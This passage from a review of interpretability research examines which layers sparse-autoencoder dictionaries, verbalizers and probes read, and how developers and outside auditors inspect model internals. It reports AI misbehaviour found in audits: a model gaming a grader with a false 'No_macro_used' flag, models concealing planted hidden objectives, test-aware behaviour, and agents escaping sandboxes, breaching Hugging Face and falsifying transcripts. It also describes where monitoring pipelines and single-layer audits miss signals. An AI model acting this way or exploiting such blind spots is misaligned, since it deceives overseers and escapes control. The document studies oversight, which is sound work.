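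*Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the assistant persona in chat models, uses Gemma 3 4B as "one of the most modern LLMs for which the official SAEs are available". The type of dictionary the study needed exists for only four of the model's 34 layers: 9, 17, 22 and 29. The study used the first three and dropped layer 29 because an experiment showed that steering there, with only five layers left to run, had little effect on the output. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) also cites both availability and suitability for its choice of the OpenSAE toolkit, which has ready-made dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B whose design suited the analysis.

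The other four papers give different reasons:

- Templeton and colleagues expected abstract features in the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. Their research dates from 2024, but the search found the version they posted in 2026.
- *ScopeSAE* (2026) places its single-layer comparison about three quarters of the way through a small Llama model, "following standard practice".
- *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) deliberately uses standard public models and dictionaries, because its aim is to audit the tools that practitioners rely on.
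- *Cyclic Ablation* (2025) studies deception in DistilGPT-2, a model of 82 million parameters, because its architecture is well studied and it takes little computing to run.

*Cyclic Ablation* also shows how a tool can determine which component gets studied. The paper first tried dictionaries on the whole residual stream, but these ruined the model's ability to predict text. It then moved to the MLP blocks in layers 2 and 3, which earlier research had linked to forming concepts. A hypothesis supported the new location, but the reason for moving was that the tool had failed on the residual stream.

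### Google's four depths

Some papers use the layers where the most tools are available, without explaining their choice. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) analyses seven models, including three from the Gemma 3 family. Google released the widest range of dictionaries for each Gemma 3 model at relative depths of 0.25, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.85. The table compares the layers at those depths, rounded to whole numbers, with the layers the paper uses.

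| Model | Total layers | Layers at Google's four depths | Layers analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 18 | 5, 9, 12, 15 | 5, 9, 12, 15 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 7, 13, 17, 22 | 7, 13, 17, 22 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 9, 17, 22, 29 | 9, 17, 22, 29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 8, 16, 21, 27 | 8, 16, 21, 27 |
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 3, 6, 8, 10 | 4, 6, 8, 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 8, 16, 21, 27 | 8, 16, 24 |
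| Pythia-70M | 6 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 3, 5 |

The Gemma rows match exactly, as expected if the researchers took the layers from the release. The Llama row is more surprising, because Llama Scope has dictionaries for all 32 layers, so the researchers didn't have to use the depths Google chose. They may have wanted to compare models at the same relative depth, which is a good reason. Even so, Google's decision about its own model seems to have determined which layers they studied in Meta's.

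Papers also tend to cover more layers when dictionaries are available for more of them. *HalluSAE* (2026), a detector for made-up answers, uses dictionaries from all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B, and *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* covers every layer of Gemma 3 27B and of two smaller Gemma 3 models. Google had supplied a dictionary for each of those layers. By contrast, *The Hypocrisy Gap* uses one layer per model, and *Many Are My Names* uses three of the four available. This comparison suggests that many researchers would study more layers if someone supplied the tools.

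Some papers are exceptions to this pattern because they take on the extra work of training their own dictionaries. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), which examines how safety training and language identity overlap inside models, trains 60 dictionaries, one for each layer of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. It uses Gemma Scope only for Gemma 2 9B. *SAFER* (2025) trains its own dictionary on a reward model, a model that scores another model's answers during training. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) starts from Llama Scope, then also adapts a dictionary to a mixture of half safety text and half general text.

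### Other explanations

Researchers outside the company that made a model need open weights to study it. This explains why nearly all of the 19 papers don't study commercial models, but not which open models they study. Llama 4 and gpt-oss-120b also have open weights, and if that were all that mattered, research would be spread more evenly across open models.

Researchers probably still use GPT-2 small largely because they can compare their results with earlier work. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tests methods for finding circuits, and three of its tasks use this seven-year-old model. One is indirect object identification, in which the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The experiments ran on H100 chips, which have room for models hundreds of times larger, so hardware clearly didn't prevent the use of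 a larger model. Earlier researchers had already worked out circuits for these tasks, so the methods' output could be checked against them.

The same motive can keep researchers using a model after its scientific value has declined. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, chose its four models partly for their prominence in the field. One is GPT-2 small, which *MIB* warns is less capable than the others and may rely on qualitatively different mechanisms. Its inclusion gives anyone who enters a method in the benchmark another reason to study it.

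Hardware limits the size of model that many groups can study. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), on why models miscount letters, uses only models of 2 to 9 billion parameters because these sizes make experiments "more manageable". *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey, calls the cost of training good dictionaries and describing their features a barrier, particularly in universities. A group that can't afford to train its own dictionaries has to rely on published ones, so limited hardware can also make its research depend on which tools are available.

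But limited hardware can't explain why researchers choose certain layers, since training a dictionary takes about the same compute at any depth. There must be another reason, such as scientific interest, habit or which layers the publisher trained dictionaries for.

Researchers often give scientific reasons for choosing a layer, and some are well founded. *ScopeSAE* limits its search to layers between a quarter and three quarters of the way through the model because earlier research found that the first layers mostly assemble tokens into words and the last ones mostly prepare the next token. Researchers can also test the choice, as *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) did by trying layers 4, 12, 20 and 28. It found that dictionary features detected reworded answers slightly better in the earlier layers. A few such comparisons would justify a choice of layer better than an appeal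 to standard practice.

*Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compared circuits across six models. In models with grouped-query attention, a design in which several heads share part of their computation to save memory, circuits were concentrated in one or two heads. In models with the older design, circuits were more spread out and harder to disable. The paper recommends considering this difference when choosing which models to study. That favors models that are easier to study, but it would also move researchers away from GPT-2 and towards models that people actually use, because many recent open models, including Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3, already have grouped-query attention.

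### What happens when a new release arrives

If tools attract research, papers should start using new dictionaries after their release. The nine papers from the Gemma Scope search offer a rough test. Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025 and published dictionaries for it that December. The three papers from before June 2026, including *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) in March and *HalluSAE* in April, use Gemma 2. All six since June use Gemma 3. The switch to Gemma 3 came about six months after the dictionaries and more than a year after the model.

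The search itself could have produced much of this pattern, even though it looks like good evidence that researchers followed the tools. It would have missed a paper that studied Gemma 3 with probes in the summer of 2025, because there would have been no reason to mention Gemma Scope in it. The nine papers do show that people who already rely on Google's dictionaries move to the new set fairly quickly. Qwen-Scope, published in May 2026, appears in *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) by October and in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) in November.

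New models have not fully replaced old ones in interpretability papers. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) draws its six models from those with dictionaries on Neuronpedia, ranging from GPT-2 small to Gemma 3. *Behavioral Compositionality* includes GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M alongside its Gemma 3 models. Once a model has a dictionary on Neuronpedia, adding it to a paper takes little work.

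Criticism may also affect which methods researchers choose. Graichen and colleagues found that probing studies of BERT-like models fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, after an influential critique of probing. Interest in those models was already falling, so the critique can't explain the whole drop. But if the drop was partly a response to it, researchers do sometimes give up an easy method when someone points out its flaws.

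### How strong is the causal case?

There is good evidence that researchers who work with published dictionaries choose what to study partly by which dictionaries are available. Some say that availability decided their model or layer, others analyse models at exactly the depths Google favoured, and coverage tends to grow as more dictionaries become available. Outside the sample, a study of whether models can tell that they are being tested followed the same pattern. It measured behaviour in 37 models but centred its internal analysis on two small Gemma models with dictionaries. How much of the field works this way is unknown, because the searches targeted exactly this kind of paper.

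Convenience clearly affects which models researchers study. A researcher may choose GPT-2 small because it takes little compute to run, because its circuits are already known, or because a benchmark includes it. More dictionaries for large models would remove only some of the reasons for studying small ones.

The evidence for clustering is weakest for layers and components across the field, because nobody has counted which ones get studied. It is also hard to tell whether a layer was chosen on scientific grounds or for convenience, because publishers such as Anthropic have scientific reasons for their choices. If a publisher releases dictionaries only for a layer it chose for such reasons, later users will study that layer because it is the one they can download, and their choice will be only as sound as the publisher's original guess.

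Gemma 3 would allow a better test, because Google released the model about nine months before it released its dictionaries for it in December 2025. Someone could collect every interpretability paper on Gemma 3 from before and after the dictionary release, whatever its method, and record which layers and components each one analyzes. If the dictionaries influence where researchers look, papers that use dictionaries should concentrate on Google's four depths after the release, while papers that use only probes should stay about as spread out as before.

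## Where do developers and outside auditors actually look?

Research papers are only indirect evidence about audits, because the inspections that can delay a commercial model's release mostly happen inside the company that made it. A developer has the weights, the saved training checkpoints and far more chips than a university, so it can train its own dictionaries instead of waiting for published ones. If developers also examine only one or two locations in a model, a shortage of published tools can't be the reason.

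Anthropic describes its inspections in system cards, the long documents it publishes alongside new models.

### What Anthropic read in Claude Mythos Preview

The card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic published in April 2026, has a long white-box section built mainly on a dictionary and an activation verbalizer. The dictionary covers one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. Anthropic trained it on a snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The verbalizer is an earlier version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic trained to describe a single token's activation in words. The card's list of methods gives the dictionary's depth, but not its size, the model component it reads, or the verbalizer's depth.

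The researchers also used directions for emotions and personality traits. They found the emotion directions by comparing activations on stories whose characters felt different emotions, and the trait directions by comparing samples from models prompted to behave differently. To steer the model, they added one of these directions, or one from the dictionary, to the residual stream at every token, sometimes at several layers.

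Anthropic ran these analyses on early versions of Mythos Preview and warns that the results may not fully represent the final model. It also found that the effect of steering with a given feature often changed during post-training, so a feature that encouraged some behaviour in one snapshot might not do so a few weeks later. The choice of snapshot therefore limits what an audit covers, just as the choice of layer does.

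### How the monitoring pipeline worked

Anthropic used the dictionary to search for trouble in transcripts from the model's training, at a scale it had not tried before. The search had four steps:

1. An automated pipeline built contrasting pairs of examples for a list of concepts chosen in advance, including reward hacking (gaming the measure of success), deception, distress and awareness of being tested. It used the pairs to find the matching features. Researchers added other features that they had noticed while reading individual transcripts.
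2. Anthropic periodically sampled transcripts and recorded each feature's highest activation in each one. It flagged a transcript if that value was in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set.
3. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters. The pipeline dropped clusters where the feature was active for a dull reason, for example because the model was reading about deception or writing a story with a liar in it.
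4. After a further filter for concerning behaviour, people read the worst clusters.

The 99th percentile is relative to the calibration set. If the sampled transcripts resemble that set, each feature flags about 1% of them whether or not anything is wrong, so finding real problems depends mostly on the later filtering.

In one episode that the pipeline caught, Mythos Preview had to delete files as part of a code change. A bug in the training task left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. While it was considering this workaround, a feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active. The solution was valid, and someone checking only the result might well have passed it. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding such solutions could teach the model to ignore restrictions that it internally represents as wrong to break.

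The pipeline would miss any kind of misbehaviour that nobody put on the list, or that leaves no clear trace two thirds of the way through the model, unless it also activated one of the listed features.

Anthropic used the verbalizer to check whether the model suspected a test without saying so. They applied it to only the colon after the word "Assistant", which marks the start of the model's turn, because the model often stores information about its coming reply there. In Anthropic's automated behavioural tests, 7.6% of turns showed some awareness of being tested, mostly unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In 465 transcripts from use inside the company, only seven of about 2,700 turns showed any such awareness.

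Anthropic also built a linear probe for the same purpose, but it was noisy and correlated only weakly with the verbalizer. Because the two tools agree so poorly, the 7.6% is more useful for comparing sets of transcripts than for estimating how often the model suspects a test.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6

The 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes what Anthropic calls an initial effort to audit a frontier model through its internal representations. Researchers had noticed that some features related to fake or suspicious content became more active on test-like prompts as training went on. They suppressed these features and reran the behavioural tests. In one scenario, the model had to build a content filter under competitive pressure, and some of the available user data was labelled "Do Not Use". The model normally refused to use that data. With the "fake or suspicious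 content" feature suppressed, it used the data and wrote that doing so broke the policy.

Part of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour therefore seems to depend on recognising tests, although none of the interventions made it behave worse than Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1. The researchers also took ten samples on each of 100 test-like prompts without steering, and found that four features together predicted misbehaviour only weakly. They used an earlier snapshot for this because the final version produced too few samples that didn't mention being tested. Anthropic recommends in the same card that white-box audits become a standard part of safety testing before release.

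Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 adds attribution graphs, which estimate how much each dictionary feature contributed to an output. In one test, researchers gave the model a simple sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and an attribution graph confirmed this. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active on the original problem, and it outweighed the feature for the tool's result.

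For Opus 4.6, Anthropic also computed and added steering directions for evaluation awareness at every layer. As with linear probes, covering every layer takes little extra compute.

### Natural language autoencoders and their price

Anthropic's verbalizers are natural language autoencoders. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain how Anthropic makes them. The verbalizer and its partner, the reconstructor, both start as copies of the model under inspection. The verbalizer takes an activation h from one layer and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces an estimate ĥ. Training adjusts both models to reduce the average value of ‖h − ĥ‖², and the team measures success by the fraction of variance explained:

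FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the mean activation, so a verbalizer scores 0 if its descriptions are no more useful than guessing the mean every time, and 1 if the reconstruction is perfect. Anthropic's verbalizers reach 0.6 to 0.8. An auditor who reads their output sees a partial summary of one location.

The verbalizers for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 all read the residual stream two thirds of the way through the model. Saving compute can't explain that depth, because the reconstructor contains only the layers up to the one being read and would need slightly less compute if that layer were earlier.

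The compute required helps explain why training covers only one layer of each model. For Gemma 3 27B, the main training stage for a single layer took 1.5 days on 16 H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours, and raised the variance explained from 0.38 to 0.71. Training on all 62 layers one after another would take the same 16 chips about three months. By comparison, training the dictionary for one location in the 80-layer example would take about 18 hours on a single H100 once the activations were on disk.

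Reading with a verbalizer is also slow, because it generates about 500 tokens for every activation. A 10,000-token transcript would produce around five million tokens of description, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token in anything longer. They also rule out reading every token during a training run, though dictionaries and linear probes might use little enough compute to do so.

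The alternative is to sample tokens, but a sample can miss the relevant ones. To measure unspoken awareness of testing in Opus 4.6, the team used a verbalizer to read 50 random tokens from each transcript. It found awareness in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven where the model never mentioned a test. But on one evaluation, which gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the verbalizer found less awareness than the model had expressed openly. The 50 tokens mostly missed the short passage where the model mentioned a test, and even the tokens next to that passage showed no sign of awareness.

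Despite these limits, the verbalizer can reveal things that the transcript does not. In one training task, Mythos Preview had to avoid macros, but it used one anyway and set a variable called No_macro_used to True. A careful reader of the code could have noticed that this value was wrong. The verbalizer also described reasoning that the model had not written down, about a grader and about the variable as a way to mislead it.

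### The same depth in model after model

Anthropic also trained the two verbalizers for open models that Neuronpedia offers. The table compares their depths with those of the tools for Claude.

| Model | Tool | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Dictionaries | 0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | Verbalizers | About 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Steering directions for evaluation awareness | Every layer |
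| Claude Mythos Preview | Dictionary | About 0.67 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Verbalizer | 0.66 (layer 41 of 62) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Verbalizer | 0.66 (layer 53 of 80) |

Since 2024, Anthropic has moved from reading halfway through the model to reading about two thirds of the way through. Goodfire's dictionaries and one of Google's four favoured depths are near the same point. These layers may well be a good place to read, but the three groups probably follow each other's research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent comparisons of layers would be.

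The table also fits the prediction that tools requiring more resources to build will be used on fewer layers. The tools that need their own training read one layer per model, while the steering directions, which need almost no training, are at every layer. This evidence comes from only one company and a handful of tools.

Limited computing power doesn't fully explain why dictionaries cover only some locations, though, because a large developer could train modest ones for every location. Staff time may be the tighter limit. In a pipeline like the one for Mythos Preview, each extra layer would need its features matched to the list of concepts, along with its own calibration and manual review.

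### Tests on models with a planted problem

Researchers can test whether these methods catch hidden flaws by planting one in a model. In a 2025 study, Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit the biases of reward models. Its training text included invented documents about a University of Oxford paper that supposedly listed 52 such biases, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate and scoring responses lower when they advise people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal why it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three identified its hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only chat with the model, did not.

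Anthropic later gave the same task to AI agents. The agents succeeded with a dictionary trained on the planted model's own data but failed with one trained on data without the invented documents. The successful dictionary may therefore have been mostly a convenient way to search those documents.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both a dictionary and a verbalizer on generic data. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then used different combinations of tools to investigate a model with planted odd habits. The agent succeeded if its report established that the model had learned that these habits exploited known reward-model biases. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports with a rubric that the researchers had tuned until its results matched their own judgement of 22 reports.

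Agents with the verbalizer could find the root cause without seeing any training data, and did better than agents without the verbalizer. The dictionary did not reliably help in any configuration. It had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias. The verbalizer did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found. It also gave no benefit when agents could search the early training text, because searching for "reward model" turned up the Oxford documents almost at once. The researchers had changed an older rubric to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals. The change was probably fair, but it favours agents with a verbalizer.

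The layer made a large difference. For this test, the team read the residual stream just before the midpoint, because earlier Anthropic research had found a feature for reward-model bias there. Verbalizers at two thirds depth, Anthropic's usual choice, often mentioned specific biases but never reward models. An auditor using that depth would have learned that the model tends to put chocolate in recipes, but could easily have missed the connection to reward models.

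The verbalizer might also have succeeded by repeating the Oxford documents instead of reading the activation. It started as a copy of the planted model, which had already learned them. The failure at two thirds depth counts against this explanation. If the later verbalizers started from the same model, they had learned the same documents and still didn't mention reward models.

In a real audit, nobody would know in advance which layer to use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer misses whatever is absent from the layer it reads, and say it is unclear whether production models are equally sensitive to the choice of layer. Their evidence covers one concept in one small and fairly old model, but it shows directly that a tool can succeed at one depth and miss the central fact at another. The tool failed at the same depth Anthropic used for the Opus 4.6 verbalizer.

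*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark, suggests that asking good questions may reveal more than any of these tools. It contains 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. None of the models discloses its behaviour when asked directly. An AI investigator tried to identify each behaviour with different sets of tools, and the most effective tools used other language models to write varied prompts for the target model.

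The difficulty of an audit also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that learned it from invented documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations, and further training models not to confess made auditing harder still. The Haiku model learned about its biases from invented documents, so it may have been one of the easier cases.

### What outsiders can see

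The verbalizer helped most when the agents had no access to training data. Outside auditors of commercial models usually don't have that access, but they usually can't read the activations either. Their public work is on open models, such as the two with verbalizers on Neuronpedia. Neuronpedia's API allows 120 requests an hour, each covering up to 16 tokens, so reading every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take more than five hours. Neuronpedia grants higher limits on request. Anthropic has released code for training a verbalizer at another layer, but auditors without the chips to do that will read at the layer Anthropic chose, two thirds of the way through the model.

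METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has had more access than most outsiders. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In a separate review that March, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to commit sabotage, using an unredacted copy of the company's report and other materials. Both assessments gave METR information the public lacked, but reading a company's account of its white-box tests does not let an auditor choose the layer or run the tests itself.

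An incident at OpenAI shows how much an investigation can depend on what models write. In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI. Their evidence was about 1,300 transcripts, the agents' written reasoning and a message board, according to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), a blog post on the published reports. The agents had looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts, and METR found successful small-scale tampering in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

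Henry searched METR's 91-page report and found no use of the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic", and reports the same for OpenAI's own 51 pages. Someone may still have looked inside the model, but METR could not even send prompts to the main model involved, an unreleased research model, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. OpenAI's stated remedy also relies on text. The company says its usual monitoring of written reasoning, which was not running at the time, would have caught the agents more than a day before the breach.

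The available tools may have been unsuited to the case. Henry quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with large models, complex environments and long chains of reasoning. If that is right, the lack of white-box evidence after the breach reflects the immaturity of the tools more than the convenience of certain layers.

METR had even less access for its next review of Anthropic. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, argues that severe, pervasive misalignment in its models' behaviour is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, partly because of the company's own alignment assessment. It lists as a limitation that the models may be aware of being tested more often than Anthropic believes. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section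 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They used only the internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions while the company checked the text.

Five days earlier, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had announced access similar to an employee's for a METR team, but this came too late for that review. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools. If those tools include the dictionaries and verbalizers, METR could read activations in Claude itself, and outside white-box work would no longer be confined to open models. In the same article, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, cautions that evaluators'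 expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

Auditors may find it harder to publish their results than to obtain them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic could object to publishing details of a model's internals for the same reason, so METR might be able to inspect Claude's activations but not publish which layers it had read.

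## At what depth can safety-relevant signals be read, and at what depth do they act?

An audit of one layer can find a problem only if that layer contains some trace of it. In Anthropic's test with the planted reward-model flaw, verbalizers at the company's usual depth missed the central fact. Researchers check whether that case is typical by running layer sweeps, which repeat one measurement at many depths of the same model.

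A probe sweep finds the depths at which an inspector can read a property, while a steering or ablation sweep finds the depths at which changing the property changes the model's behaviour. These depths can differ because the residual stream is a running sum, though papers often treat them as the same. Suppose layer 20 of an 80-layer model detects that a request is harmful, and layers 25 to 35 use this to start a refusal. Later layers don't have to erase the information, so a probe might work from layer 20 to layer 80, but steering at layer 50 would come too late to change the decision.

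An auditor can detect a signal at any depth where it is readable, but an intervention is only informative at a depth where the signal still influences the model's behavior. If Anthropic had suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's features for fake or suspicious content at a depth where they no longer influenced anything, the model would have kept behaving well and the result would have been falsely reassuring.

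### Evaluation awareness in 35 open models

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) first measured it from the outside, by asking 37 open models whether conversations came from an evaluation or from deployment. Of these models, 24 did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for human annotators.

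Much of this ability came from recognizing format. On prompts where benchmark-style formatting and actual purpose varied independently, the best score fell to 0.622. The chat version of Gemma 2 9B dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, close to guessing. Framing still affected how often models complied with harmful requests. Telling them that a grader would assess the response lowered average compliance by 4.8 percentage points, and calling the situation hypothetical raised Qwen2-7B's compliance by 30 points.

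Nayan and colleagues built a probe for every layer of 35 of the models. Each probe used the difference between average activations on evaluation-like and deployment-like prompts to score questions about whether the model was under its developer's oversight. Across these models, the best layer had a median relative depth of 0.46. The strongest probe, at layer 6 of the chat version of Llama 3.2 1B, scored 0.860. The team concludes that models encode the signal early and that very few peak past the midpoint.

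The paper's results don't support its claim about the midpoint. Of the 36 model variants it lists, 15 peak past the midpoint. Ten peak in roughly the first fifth of the model and eight after two thirds, so the median is near the middle even though rather few variants peak there.

The best layer also changes within a single model. Qwen3-14B uses the same weights with its reasoning mode on or off, but its probe peaked at layer 33 of 40 with reasoning off and at layer 6 with it on, with similar scores (0.684 and 0.696). When the team switched ten Gemma models from the original questions to the prompts that separate format from purpose, the best layer moved by more than half the network's depth in four of them. In the base version of Gemma 3 12B, it moved from layer 46 to layer 2. Rewording the original questions, by contrast, never moved the peak by more than two layers in any of the ten.

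The probes were weak at most depths, which helps explain these jumps. The AUROC averaged about 0.53 over all layers and variants, and in 12 variants the average across layers was below chance. The team picked each model's best layer by its score on the same questions used for the reported results, so some of the peaks may be due in large part to luck.

A better probe might have produced steadier curves. For the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the team also tried logistic regression, which fits a direction to separate labelled examples. It scored at least 0.98, even on reworded questions that pushed the model's own accuracy well below chance, while the simpler difference of averages stayed near chance on those questions. The typical peak depth of 0.46 therefore applies to one rather crude kind of probe and should not be taken as the depth at which models represent being tested.

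### Steering one layer and steering several

The team then tested whether the direction affects behaviour. Adding it at a single layer changed three models' ability to tell evaluations from deployment by at most 0.017 AUROC. Adding it at layers 4, 9 and 15 of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B lowered AUROC from 0.676 to 0.552. Adding a random direction of the same size at the same layers changed AUROC by only 0.009.

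The three-layer intervention also affected two other tasks. It made the model label every deployment prompt in the oversight test as an evaluation, and it changed the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points in either direction. Pushing Llama towards "deployment" made it safer and pushing it towards "evaluation" made it riskier, which is the opposite of the usual worry that models behave well only when they suspect a test.

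Nayan and colleagues steered single layers in Gemma and Qwen models and several layers only in Llama. They take the contrast in results as evidence that changing behaviour requires intervening at several layers, but the difference could come from the model. A fairer test would compare steering one layer with steering three in the same model, at the same total strength.

*Stories in Space* (2026) provides some independent support for their reading. It steered a model at one layer, chosen because probes worked nearly best there, and found no change in behaviour. Probes at later depths showed that the effect was present at the steered layer but faded within a few layers, which the paper attributes to the model repairing itself. When a range of layers was steered instead, the effect lasted to the output.

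Steering a single layer can be enough to change a model's responses, however. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, steered four models one layer at a time and had GPT-5.4 rate, from 0 to 3, how clearly each response showed awareness of being tested. The average ratings were below 0.1 without steering. Steering the most effective layer raised them by about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. Qwen3-32B responded erratically and sometimes returned nothing.

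The two studies measured different outcomes, which may explain the disagreement. It may be easier to make a model talk about tests than to change how well it recognises them. Heidari and colleagues may also have steered the model more strongly, since at full strength the vector they added was as long as an average activation.

Their probes' performance varied across layers, as it did for Nayan and colleagues. All six models they probed had at least one layer with an AUROC above 0.7, but several layers fell below chance, especially in the Olmo models. A probe with an AUROC of 0.3 ranks examples backwards about as reliably as one with an AUROC of 0.7 ranks them correctly. An auditor who knew the ranking was reversed could flip the probe's sign, but a real audit may not have the labelled cases needed to detect the reversal.

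Nvidia's Nemotron, a model with 49 billion parameters, shows how reading a single location could mislead someone. A probe for whether the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use scored about 0.8 on the last token of the prompt in the earliest layers, but near chance in all later layers. Averaging over all the prompt's tokens gave a score of about 0.3 in the middle and late layers, which indicates a signal with the sign reversed. This reversal appeared on an honesty benchmark, whereas the team had set the probe's decision threshold on mathematics and trivia benchmarks. Anyone who had read only the last token at two thirds depth would have concluded that Nemotron does not distinguish tests from ordinary use.

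Even a probe that separates tests from chats may not predict what the model will do. Within a set of 1,000 benchmark prompts, the correlation between probe scores and ratings of how much the model voiced awareness of being tested stayed below 0.19 at every layer of every model. In four of the six models, the probe did no better than random directions. There was little awareness to predict, since at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed none. Still, the direction that could make a model talk about tests poorly predicted when it would do so on its own.

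### Truthfulness stays readable after steering stops working

Truthfulness shows the clearest separation between the depths where a signal can be read and the depths where it acts. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared ten depths in chat versions of three models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They used probes to read whether an answer to a trivia question was true and whether a restaurant or shop review was positive. To steer, they added the difference between the average activations for true and false answers, or for positive and negative reviews, scaled to a fixed proportion of the size of the activation it was added to. These are the results for Gemma.

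| Relative depth | Truthfulness: probe AUROC | Truthfulness: steering effect | Sentiment: probe AUROC | Sentiment: steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.821 | 0.014 | 0.831 | 0.002 |
| 0.25 | 0.894 | 0.125 | 0.922 | 0.086 |
| 0.375 | 0.947 | 0.368 | 0.975 | 0.515 |
| 0.4375 | 0.968 | 0.561 | 0.978 | 0.732 |
| 0.5 | 0.971 | 0.381 | 0.977 | 0.967 |
| 0.5625 | 0.964 | 0.046 | 0.977 | 0.931 |
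| 0.625 | 0.959 | 0.047 | 0.972 | 0.772 |
| 0.75 | 0.953 | 0.030 | 0.969 | 0.627 |
| 0.875 | 0.949 | 0.033 | 0.967 | 0.564 |

The steering effect for truthfulness is the change in the model's preference for the correct answer over the best wrong one. For sentiment, it is the change in the model's preference for positive next words over negative ones. The two columns use different scales, so values can be compared only across depths within the same column.

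Between layers 24 and 27 of Gemma's 48, steering for truthfulness lost nearly nine tenths of its effect, while the probe's score dropped by less than 0.01. The pattern was the same in Llama and Qwen, where steering peaked at relative depths of 0.31 and 0.44. By a depth of 0.625, its effect had fallen to 20% of its peak or less in all three models. Probe scores hardly changed from a depth of 0.375 onwards.

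Sentiment, by contrast, remained steerable at a depth of 0.875 in every model, and in Llama and Qwen the effect was strongest there. This may be because the team looked only at the next word after "Overall, the experience was", and steering near the end of the model can directly raise the scores of words like "great". *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), which also measures changes in the probability of output tokens, recommends late layers for some concepts too. For one of them, steering Gemma 2 2B was more efficient at layer 24, close to the output, than at the middle layer.

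Reading and steering also favour different directions within a layer. Sadeghi and Becker write Δμ for the difference between the two average activations and Σ for the way activations vary within each group. They then test a family of directions

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

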